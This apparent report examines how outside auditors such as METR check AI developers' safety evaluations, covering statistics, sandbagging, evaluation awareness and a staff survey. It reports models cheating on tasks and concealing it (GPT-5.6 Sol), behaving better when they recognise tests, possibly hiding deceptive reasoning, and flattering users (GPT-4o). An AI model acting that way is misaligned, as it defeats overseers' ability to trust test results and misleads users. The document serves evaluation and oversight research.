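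METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. It reports that OpenAI counted nine as adopted, but METR's table adds up to eight. The table lists one more, on clear criteria for "High" capability, as only partly addressed because OpenAI had not published any. Counting that one as adopted would explain the difference. OpenAI's model card gives only totals for all the reviewers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. The card also gives reasons for rejecting the other three urgent ones. For instance, OpenAI declined to apply a technique that picks the best of several attempts to every test because it expected little further gain.

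Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find and correct mistakes in laboratory procedures. An earlier model, o3, was close to OpenAI's "High" level and had beaten the expert score on every biology test except ProtocolQA, three of the four. A fault in this test could therefore have affected whether OpenAI classed a model as dangerous. METR reports that an earlier version of ProtocolQA had overstated performance. OpenAI fixed the test and retested all the models. It also checked that refusals were not lowering the scores, and added a new test based on procedures that are not available online. On the corrected ProtocolQA, every model scored below the median expert's 42%.

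This error had made the models look more capable, and so more dangerous, than they were. Correcting it also helped OpenAI's case for release. That is no reason to distrust the correction, but an auditor would want to know whether OpenAI looked as hard for errors that made the models look less capable. OpenAI's record on this is fairly good. Four of METR's six urgent recommendations concerned elicitation, so they would have tended to expose hidden ability or clarify how OpenAI had looked for it. METR judged that OpenAI had implemented all four.

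### Facts only the developer has

An outside evaluator with plenty of time and computing power still does not know how the developer trained the model. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and evaluators read it for signs of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). If the developer had penalised the model during training for writing down plans to deceive someone, the model might have learned to leave such plans out of its written reasoning while still following them. Reasoning that shows no such plans would then be weak evidence of good behaviour, and the evaluator could not tell this from the reasoning itself.

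When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it sent OpenAI a checklist of questions about the model and its training. OpenAI summarised its answers in the system card. It said that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It also said that the abilities METR measured fitted the trend OpenAI expected from the growth in computing power. OpenAI reported knowing of no evidence that contradicted METR's main results, and of no technique or internal tool that would drastically improve the model's performance.

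METR had some evidence of its own besides these answers. It used another model to review 789 of GPT-5's runs and found no clear sign of sandbagging. The checklist made METR more confident that the results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). But when METR used the checklist again for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it said it had not verified OpenAI's answers and was assuming they were true. Its conclusion that the model posed little risk therefore depended partly on those answers being true.

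A signed answer that the auditor cannot check is informative only to the extent that a developer whose training had spoiled the test would be less likely to sign it. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer's training has spoiled the test. A developer with nothing to hide will sign a statement denying it. If half the developers whose training had spoiled the test would also sign, out of ignorance or dishonesty, a signature lowers the probability to about 5%. If all of them would sign, it stays at 10%.

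A developer is more likely to hesitate to make a false statement if a named person signs it, if it is specific, and if records exist that could later disprove it. "We did nothing to compromise the evaluation" is hard to disprove, but a single training file could contradict "No stage of training rewarded or penalised the content of the model's reasoning". Staff asked to sign the more specific statement might also check whether it is true and learn something they did not know.

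Honest staff can still be wrong. If OpenAI had signed a statement on 11 November 2025 that METR had a sound final version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it would have had to qualify that statement the next day. Answers that begin "there is no known" have a similar weakness, since a company that has never looked for a better elicitation technique can truthfully say it knows of none. OpenAI later gave a more useful answer for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, saying that it had shared any such techniques with METR, which could then try them.

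It is better still to see some of the evidence behind an assertion. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might work against the people using it. Anthropic had scanned the model's training tasks for incentives to seek power, and METR at first considered the published information about the scan a significant weakness. Anthropic then privately shared more about the results and told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, which METR would not have learned from a bare assurance that the tasks were fine. Staff had done a basic check of those tasks by hand. METR downgraded its objection to a minor one.

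Anthropic also told METR about methodological problems in another experiment, which tested whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. The model had probably done worse than Anthropic reported, which was slightly reassuring, but the admission also made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems elsewhere in the report. Both reactions seem right. When developers admit errors, auditors will sometimes trust their other results a little less, but auditors should be careful not to punish developers so heavily that they stop admitting errors.

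METR has continued to ask for this kind of information. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR non-public information about their most capable internal models and how they monitored those models.

### Models that recognise a test

Test results may not carry over to real use if the model can tell that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness or test awareness. This can happen even when the developer has tested the right version, tried hard to elicit its abilities and answered every question about its training. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes a case in which the model correctly named, in its reasoning, the METR task it was working on, although it guessed wrong in other runs.

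*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family. These scores also depend on the set-up. Using the same questions for every model, instead of choosing the best ones for each, could lower a score by up to 0.08.

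Models sometimes suspect a test without mentioning it, so searching transcripts for phrases like "this is probably a test" will miss some cases. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, from August 2026, describes six models whose internal activity differed between test prompts and ordinary ones, whether or not the models said so. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within months.

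Recognising a test does not necessarily change what a model does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment with a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line to tell the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days, used one task for this comparison and called the findings tentative. Still, the drop for Fable 5.2 is large, and a drop like that would make a safety test too reassuring.

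OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its performance substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. This may help explain the Fable result, because the added line revealed both that the test was a benchmark and what it measured. However, the two studies used different models and tasks, so they may have found different effects.

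Test awareness can inflate a capability score as well. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model identified the benchmark and obtained its answers. BrowseComp is meant to measure how well a model finds obscure information online, so a score that includes those cases partly measures something else.

Even a well-run safety test provides weaker evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent scenarios, the 95% upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour in scenarios of that kind is about 0.3% (3 divided by 1,000). Suppose the model recognised 800 of them as tests and would have behaved well in those regardless of how it behaves in real use. Only the other 200 then provide much evidence about real use, and the limit rises to about 1.5% (3 divided by 200). The auditor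 also can't be sure which 200 those are, because models don't always reveal their suspicions.

It therefore helps to know both how often a model recognised the test and how this affected its behaviour. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavioural audit showed internal signs of test awareness connected to something the model did. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the card gives little or no indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without that information, readers know they should be less confident in the audit, but not how much less or in which direction to adjust its results.

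Developers can measure the effect by running the same scenarios with and without cues that reveal the test, as peralice did, or by measuring the gap between the model's behavior in tests and in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI has begun to track that gap directly. An auditor with access to the model can repeat the first experiment, but the comparison with real use requires the developer's records.

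Good results may also become harder to interpret as models improve. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it found that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured by how overt this was, because OpenAI would probably notice worse behaviour too. A future model that misbehaved much less could worry METR more, because it might have learned to avoid detection. METR thought that a traditional evaluation before release cannot determine whether such a model behaves better or just hides its misbehaviour better, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

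## Whether the analysis was chosen to suit the result

A well-run experiment can still give a developer several results to choose from, because its records can be analysed in more than one way. METR's work on time horizons (the length of task that a model completes half the time) shows how far apart reasonable results can be. In March 2026, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes and then tried other methods. Leaving out the publicly available tasks gave 7 hours 11 minutes. Adjusting for errors in the estimates of how long people need for the tasks gave about 7 hours 38 minutes, and making both changes gave about 5 hours 20 minutes.

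There is a case for each figure. Models may have seen public tasks during training, which is a reason to leave those tasks out. But Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and the model's high scores on them seemed legitimate. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above eight hours, it could calculate all four figures, publish one of the three below eight hours, and give a respectable reason for its method.

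Some consequences of a method are hard to guess. METR assumes that a model's chance of success, p, falls as tasks get longer, along this curve:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and β controls how steeply the curve falls. METR finds the h and β that best fit the model's successes and failures. Opus 4.6 failed a few tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. To fit those failures, the curve has to be shallower, which makes it cross 50% later. When METR changed those failures to successes, the estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model had succeeded at more tasks in the altered data.

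METR also corrected a mistake in its calculations, and the correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. Someone with the data can find the right answer to a calculation, but there is no right answer to whether to use all tasks or only private ones, so an auditor has to check whether the developer's conclusion would hold under each reasonable option. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts at the tasks raised time horizons by 28% to 47%. But the time horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so claims about the trend are safer than claims about any one model.

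### Many outcomes and many looks

In an experiment that compares groups of people, the easiest way to get a choice of results is to measure many outcomes. Larsen and colleagues note that companies may calculate hundreds or thousands of measures for a single A/B test. If a new version of a product changes nothing, a test of one outcome at the usual 0.05 threshold has a 5% chance of falsely finding an effect. With twenty independent outcomes, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

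Splitting people into subgroups has the same effect. With six subgroups, *Multiple significance tests and the Bonferroni correction* puts the chance of correctly finding no effect at 74%, so about one such analysis in four produces a false finding. The problem is usually smaller than the calculation for independent outcomes suggests, because real outcomes tend to be related. For example, people who send a chatbot more messages also spend more time with it.

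The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With twenty outcomes, each needs a p-value below 0.0025, and the chance of any false finding is then at most 5%, whether or not the outcomes are related. The stricter threshold reduces power. A test that would detect an effect 80% of the time at the 0.05 threshold would detect it only about 41% of the time at 0.0025.

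Checking the results repeatedly can also produce false findings. Suppose a team looks at the data ten times, at equal intervals, and stops as soon as the difference is significant. If there is no real difference, the team will still find a significant one about 19% of the time. Ten independent tests would give about 40%, but each look includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to be similar. A team that kept collecting data and checking indefinitely would almost always find a significant difference.

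A team that plans ten looks at the data in advance can keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% by requiring a p-value of about 0.01 at each look. If it wants to stop whenever it likes, it needs a sequential method that is valid at any stopping time. These methods can be understood as a series of bets. The analyst starts with £1 and bets against the hypothesis that there is no difference, at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. If it is true, the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in twenty. The analyst can therefore check after every user, stop on reaching £20, and still raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time. These methods usually have less power than a single test at a fixed time.

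### Runs in which the model cheated

Analysts also have to decide which results count. This mattered enormously when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting a fault in the test or by using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software, and it calculated the time horizon in three ways:

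| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's abilities. The first would make the model roughly as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The 270-hour figure is nearly seven working weeks, and the top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work.

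Each treatment makes an assumption about what would have happened if the model had not cheated. Counting the runs as failures assumes that it would have failed every time, which is too harsh if it sometimes cheated on tasks it could have done properly. Counting them as successes assumes that it would have succeeded every time. Even dropping them assumes that the model would have done as well in those runs as in its honest ones. If it cheated mostly when it was stuck, dropping the runs removes likely failures and raises the score. In this case, dropping them also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

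Suppose that in ten attempts at a task, a model succeeds four times without cheating, fails three times without cheating, and cheats three times. Its success rate is 40% if the analyst counts the cheating as failure, 57% if the analyst drops those runs, and 70% if the analyst counts it as success. Differences like these can change the time horizon a lot, because it is the task length at which the model's success rate crosses 50%, and that rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. By a rough calculation from METR's figures for Opus 4.6, raising its success rate on 12-hour tasks from 50% to 60% would about double its time horizon.

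Two of the three estimates, 71 and 270 hours, also come from extending the curve beyond the data, because as of March none of METR's tasks took longer than 30 hours. In May, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. Only the first estimate is below that limit.

The first interval in the table ends at 40 hours, well short of the other two estimates. METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling its tasks and the model's attempts at them, so the intervals reflect uncertainty about which tasks it happened to use and how the model happened to do, but not about the scoring rule. A reader who saw only the first row could not have known that a different rule could multiply the estimate by more than twenty.

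The scoring rule matters much less when cheating is rare. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, METR used another model as a monitor to check 385 runs. The monitor flagged 27, and human reviewers confirmed cheating in 14. Marking those 14 as failures reduced the time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes, but METR's conclusions would have been the same under either rule. The count depends on how well the monitor works, because runs with undetected cheating can be scored as successes. METR's monitor had caught 95% of known examples in an earlier test. An auditor of a developer's experiment needs the detection rate of the developer's monitor, the flagged runs, the decision on each and the final score under each rule.

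There is little sign that METR picked its scoring rule to suit its result for GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting cheating as failure was already its standard method, and it published the results under the alternatives. But that rule gives the most reassuring answer, which is awkward in a test meant to rule out danger. METR therefore relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had supplied those scores, so the conclusion rested partly on the developer's own tests.

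### When the developer hopes to find nothing

A developer testing whether its model is dangerous often hopes to find no effect, so the error that suits it is missing a real danger. The standard precautions in A/B testing are good at preventing the opposite error, in which product teams, who usually hope that a change has an effect, find one that isn't there. Several habits that look careful make a missed danger more likely.

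A strict significance threshold, such as the 0.005 that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets for novel causal claims, is sensible when a company wants to advertise how much its product helps people. But a trial with an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 0.05 threshold has only about a 50% chance at 0.005. If the effect is help with building a weapon, the stricter threshold makes a reassuring finding of "no significant uplift" more likely. Under the guidelines, researchers should also report the size of the effect with a confidence interval, which lets readers see how large an effect the trial could have missed.

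Stopping a test early can also help a developer get a reassuring result. A test planned to have an 80% chance of detecting a harm has only about a 51% chance if the developer stops halfway. Sequential methods don't prevent this by themselves, because they limit false alarms, and a developer that stops early with a reassuring result has raised no alarm.

Large companies can also have too little data. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a company with $50 billion in annual revenue that wants to detect a 0.02% change in revenue, worth $10 million a year. Under their assumptions, a one-week test would need about 9.2 billion users in each group, more than the world's population. Serious harms are similarly hard to detect because they are rare. If one user in 10,000 suffers a particular harm, a test needs roughly 240,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that a new version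 doubles the rate.

A common way to detect smaller effects with the same number of people is to use each person's behaviour before the experiment to remove some of the variation between people. If behaviour before and during the experiment has a correlation of 0.7, this cuts the variance roughly in half, which is about as good as having twice as many people. Companies routinely use this technique to detect small gains. If a developer uses it to measure revenue but not harm, an auditor should ask why.

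### OpenAI's 2024 biological-threat study

A study of GPT-4, an older model, led to a public argument about these problems. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biology experts who had doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group (25 people), chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the other half could also use GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 had a special version that answered dangerous questions directly. Every participant attempted five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

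On a ten-point scale of accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. OpenAI reported that neither difference was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. Five outcomes, five tasks and two groups make 50 comparisons, so if OpenAI corrected for all of them, each needed a p-value below 0.001. By a rough calculation, a true improvement of half a standard deviation would have met that threshold less than 10% of the time with groups of 25. Without the correction, it would have been significant slightly more than half the time. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

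Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI should not have used the correction, which is meant to stop researchers from testing many things and reporting whichever looks interesting. This study had one obvious question from the beginning, whether the model makes people more accurate, and Marcus thought a single test should have answered it. He suspected an honest mistake that hid a real result, which is the opposite of what statistical abuses usually do. Walsh (2024) noted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the same differences could also have been significant with many more participants.

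Marcus seems right about the correction. Correcting for 50 comparisons makes sense if a researcher plans to announce a danger whenever any one of them looks significant, but it is a poor way to find out whether people became more accurate overall. Some of his other arguments are weaker. He observed that on all five tasks, more experts scored eight out of ten with GPT-4 than without it, and compared this to five coins all landing tails, which has a one in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so if chance had put slightly better biologists in the GPT-4 group, that group could have done better on every task. He also pointed out that on one task, four experts reached that score with GPT-4 and only one without it, but a gap at least that large in GPT-4's favour would arise by chance about 17% of the time.

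Total accuracy, if chosen after seeing the data, could also have been picked to suit the result. A critic who wanted to find a danger could misuse the freedom to choose an analysis as easily as a developer who wanted to find none. Marcus asked for a larger trial with a single test registered in advance, which would have settled the matter.

OpenAI was open about most of this. It said that the trial could detect only very large effects, and that missing a danger could be far worse than a false alarm. It also thought that GPT-4 might help experts find dangerous information. But its headline conclusion was that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift", and the lack of a significant difference cannot establish that upper limit. If the footnote refers to the experts' 0.88-point increase, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval would have been somewhere between about 1.4 and 1.9 points. OpenAI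 acknowledged that nobody had worked out how large an increase would be dangerous, so it had no agreed standard for calling any of these figures mild.

### No failures in 300 trials

Many safety tests have no control group and only count how often the model does something bad. A count of zero doesn't prove that the model is safe. A model that misbehaves in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of behaving well in all of 300 independent trials. A perfect record in 300 trials is therefore just about compatible with a true rate of 1%, by the usual 95% standard. If people used the model a million times a day, that rate would mean 10,000 incidents a day.

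If a test of n trials finds no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is about 3/n unless n is small. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max included a small test of this kind. METR ran the model ten times in each of three scenarios, which tempted it to blackmail someone, leak information or let a person die. The model did nothing harmful in any of the 30 runs. The 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of harmful behavior is 9.5% for the three scenarios together and about 26% for each one alone, so METR was right to call its sample very limited.

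The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the situations the claim is about. Running one prompt 300 times can show very little about other prompts, even if it shows a lot about that one. METR (2026) made a similar point in January about measuring which tasks a model can do with 99% reliability. Such a measurement would need about 300 highly diverse tasks of each length, because a narrow set might miss the kind of task the model fails. Fewer than 1% of the tasks would have to be faulty, since a benchmark in which 2% of the tasks are broken can't show that any model is 99% reliable.

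In a safety test, a grader that misses bad behaviour is a bigger worry than a broken task. METR's monitor for sandbagging caught 79% of artificial examples in earlier work. If a monitor with that detection rate finds no sandbagging in 300 runs, the upper limit on the sandbagging rate is about 1.3%, instead of the 1% it would be with a perfect monitor.

Exclusions have an even larger effect. One failure in 300 trials puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1.6%, so a developer that finds a reason to discard that run can lower the limit by more than a third. The reason may be valid, such as a crash in the test software. But staff tend to look harder for faults in runs with unwelcome results, so an auditor should ask whether they checked the successful runs just as carefully.

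### Making the developer show that an effect is small

An ordinary significance test assumes that there is no effect and rejects that assumption only if the data would be surprising under it. A developer that hopes for no effect can get the answer it wants by collecting too little data. Equivalence testing reverses the starting assumption. The developer first names the smallest effect that would matter, called the margin, and assumes that the true effect is at least that large. It may call the effect small only if the data would be surprising under that assumption. In practice, the confidence interval has to lie inside the margin. The full version checks both directions, but a safety test usually needs only to show that the upper limit on harm is below the margin.

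Suppose a developer tests a chatbot update and decides that an increase of 0.2 percentage points in the share of users reporting a harmful conversation would be unacceptable. In each group, 2% of users report one. With 5,000 users per group, an ordinary test finds no significant difference, but the data are consistent with an increase of up to about 0.46 points (the one-sided 95% upper limit), so the update fails an equivalence test. With 61,000 users per group and the same 2% rates, the limit is about 0.13 points and the update passes. A developer that expects no real difference would need about that many users for an 80% chance of passing, so the equivalence test gives it a commercial reason to run a large enough experiment.

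The result can depend on the choice of margin. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, the interval for the effect of AI on completing the core tasks ran from 0.24 to 2.62 times the control group's rate. The trial could not rule out a dangerous effect if the margin were a doubling, but the same data would pass if it were a tripling. A developer could always pass by choosing the margin after seeing the interval, so it needs to pre-register the margin and explain why an effect below it would be tolerable.

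Equivalence testing does not help if something in the experiment makes the effect look smaller than it is. In OpenAI's 2024 study, participants with access to GPT-4 did not have to use it, and some never did. OpenAI defended this as realistic, since a real attacker might also ignore the model. But if determined attackers would use it more than the participants did, adding more participants would only narrow the interval around an estimate that is too low.

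## Whether the result supports the safety claim

A developer's written conclusion can claim more than its results support. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) contains an example that outsiders can follow closely. Anthropic concluded that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was "very low", based mainly on the survey of 16 staff described earlier, which METR reviewed.

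### The survey behind the claim

Anthropic had planned to rely on benchmarks. It set a threshold for each one and reasoned that a model scoring below the thresholds could not do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 exceeded most of the thresholds. On one set of research tasks it scored 0.61, just above the threshold of 0.6. On another task it used experimental software to make a piece of code run 427 times as fast, and Anthropic estimated that even a 300-fold speedup would take a person about 40 hours. The company therefore turned to its staff. In the model's system card, Anthropic called the resulting case "more tenuous than for any previous model".

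Eleven of the 16 said the model was unlikely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three said it probably could with better tools, and two thought it already could. Anthropic contacted those five because several had given other answers that seemed to conflict with this one. For example, some thought the model was unlikely to manage week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five either had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection, and the published total was 0 of 16.

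METR found several faults in this procedure, and most of them have familiar names in experimental design:

| What Anthropic did | Name of the fault | METR's rating | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk | Selective re-measurement | Minor | Contact everyone, or a random sample |
| Counted someone who never directly answered as a no | Missing data | Significant | Report the missing answer separately |
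| Made "below 50%" the lowest possible answer | Coarse scale | Significant | Offer "below 1%", or accept any percentage |
| Hinted at the expected answer in the title and wording | Leading question | Minor | Use neutral wording |
| Relied on staff to judge what AI could do in their work | Poor calibration | Significant | Compare their estimates with measured results |
| Asked 16 people | Small sample | Minor | Ask more people |

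Contacting people who may have misread a question is reasonable and can make a count more accurate. Suppose 20 of 100 staff believe a model meets the threshold, and one person in ten ticks the wrong box. The first count is 26, made up of 18 people who meant yes and eight who meant no. If the company contacts those 26 and corrects the eight mistakes, the count falls to 18, which is closer to the true figure of 20. But nobody contacts the two people who ticked no and meant yes, so the remaining errors all make the model look safer.

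This assumes that the conversations only clear up misunderstandings. METR thought people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct message than in a survey. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had not seen the messages. An auditor could test for pressure by having someone who did not know the original answers ask a random selection of all 16 people the same questions. If answers changed in both directions, the follow-ups probably clarified people's views.

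Anthropic told METR that the person who never directly answered "was clearly answering something different". If so, that person's answer to the original question is still missing. METR proposed a more accurate summary, in which one participant did not directly answer and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after follow-up. One answer out of 16 would hardly have changed the decision. METR still rated the missing answer as a more serious fault than the follow-ups, probably because it made the published sentence wrong.

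The wording of the survey may have lowered the answers too. Anthropic told staff in the first line that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling out a higher risk level, and put the most important question in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR objected to the way this might steer staff, not to telling them the survey's purpose. The question also concerned "modest" improvements to the tools around the model, but Anthropic left out "modest" in the risk report, which made the result sound stronger than it was. In the system card, Anthropic mentioned that some participants thought Opus 4.6 could already do the job with sufficiently powerful tools.

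METR also doubted that staff could judge such things accurately, especially the limits of a model they had not used much. Participants estimated that the model increased their own productivity by anywhere from 30% to 700%. Their jobs differ, but a range that wide is a reason to be cautious. Anthropic had included people who were not heavy users because heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, but it acknowledged that people with little experience of a model may not have an informed opinion of it.

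The small sample would have mattered even if every answer had been sound. If Anthropic had chosen the 16 at random from its technical staff and none had said yes, up to 17% of all technical staff could still have answered yes if asked (the 95% upper confidence limit). Anthropic also had not decided in advance how many yes answers would count against the model. It said only that it would expect "many" for a model that had crossed the threshold.

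### From "unlikely" to "very low"

The coarse scale was the most serious problem because the final claim was so strong. A survey whose lowest answer is "below 50%" can support the claim that staff think the model probably can't replace an entry-level researcher, but not the claim that the chance of it doing so is very low.

Anthropic then argued that if the model cannot replace an entry-level researcher, it cannot automate all of AI research, which seems right. It treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, such as weapons development, and concluded that the risk from automated research in any field was very low. METR thought AI research was probably a good indicator but wanted an explicit argument for this, such as one comparing the model with human experts in each field.

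METR also objected that AI could be dangerous before it automates everything. If models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously. METR agreed with four of the five main claims it identified in this part of the report. It was uncertain about the fifth, that the model's inability to fully automate research was enough to consider the risk low.

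Anthropic's language also became more confident. In the system card, the company said it was in a "gray zone" where the distance to the threshold was unclear. In the body of the risk report, it said the model was not at, or very close to, full automation, and that this was enough to consider the risk "low for the time being". Two pages later, it rated the overall risk "very low". Part of the difference is legitimate, because automating all research is a much higher threshold than replacing one junior researcher. But Anthropic cited no new evidence for lowering its rating from "low" to "very low".

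METR (2026) judged the conclusion right but the evidence for it inadequate. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed partly because the model had by then been in public use for months, evidence that Anthropic did not have when it released the model in February. Those months of use are good evidence that the release turned out safely, but waiting to see whether anything goes wrong is a poor way to test a model that might be dangerous.

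The survey mattered less than Anthropic's account might suggest. The company's policy required two safeguards for a model that crossed the threshold, a certain level of security and a written case that the risks from misaligned goals were acceptable. Opus 4.6 already had the security, and Anthropic prepared the written case anyway because it was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold. METR expected Anthropic to correct the count and restore the word "modest", but it recommended the original version of its review to readers because that version describes the report as Anthropic first published it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either version but did not.

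For its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18 people and did not follow up with any of them. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would have fallen if it had talked to the respondents, as they had the previous time.

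The published totals rise from 0 of 16 for the older model to 5 of 18 for the newer one, which is just large enough to be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.047). The first answers show no increase (5 of 16 and 5 of 18), so the apparent jump comes from the change in procedure. The lack of a real increase is not reassuring either, because Anthropic's other measurements showed that Mythos Preview was considerably more capable. Either the survey is not very sensitive to what models can do, or the two groups of people had different standards.

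Anthropic described the second survey as consistent with Mythos Preview not being a replacement for an entry-level researcher. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Claude Mythos the System Card* that Anthropic should have asked whether the answers were inconsistent with the model being a replacement, and he thought they were not inconsistent with it. His question is a good test of any claim that a result is "consistent with" safety, because the result supports the claim only if a dangerous model would have been less likely to produce it.

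### An update that users liked

Anthropic at least asked its staff about the ability it was worried about. When OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it did not measure sycophancy, the behaviour that later forced it to withdraw the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) frankly describes what the company did before the release. It tested the model's abilities, checked whether malicious users could do harm with it, and asked experienced staff to spend time talking to it. The company's A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use.

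Nearly all the results were good, but some of the staff who talked to the model said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, although its published rules for its models discourage it and staff had discussed the risk. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' impressions because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

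A thumbs-up rating is a proxy metric, a measurement that stands in for something harder to measure, such as whether a chatbot's answers are good for the people who get them. A proxy is useful as long as the two rise and fall together. OpenAI weakened that connection by using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal when training the update, which pushed the model towards answers that people rate highly. It then used the same kind of ratings to test whether the update was an improvement, so a good score was likely whether or not the answers had become better for people. An auditor should therefore ask which of a test's outcomes the developer had also used as training targets.

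Companies with long experience of A/B testing have found ways to protect themselves from bad proxies. *A Dirty Dozen*, by Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, describes twelve mistakes seen repeatedly in thousands of experiments at Microsoft. According to a summary by the blogger acolyer, Microsoft's teams choose a main outcome that changes within a short experiment and also predicts long-term value. They add guardrail metrics, which do not measure success but should not get much worse with a release. On Microsoft's news site, page load time is one guardrail. A sycophancy score would be an obvious guardrail for a chatbot, and OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process after withdrawing the update.

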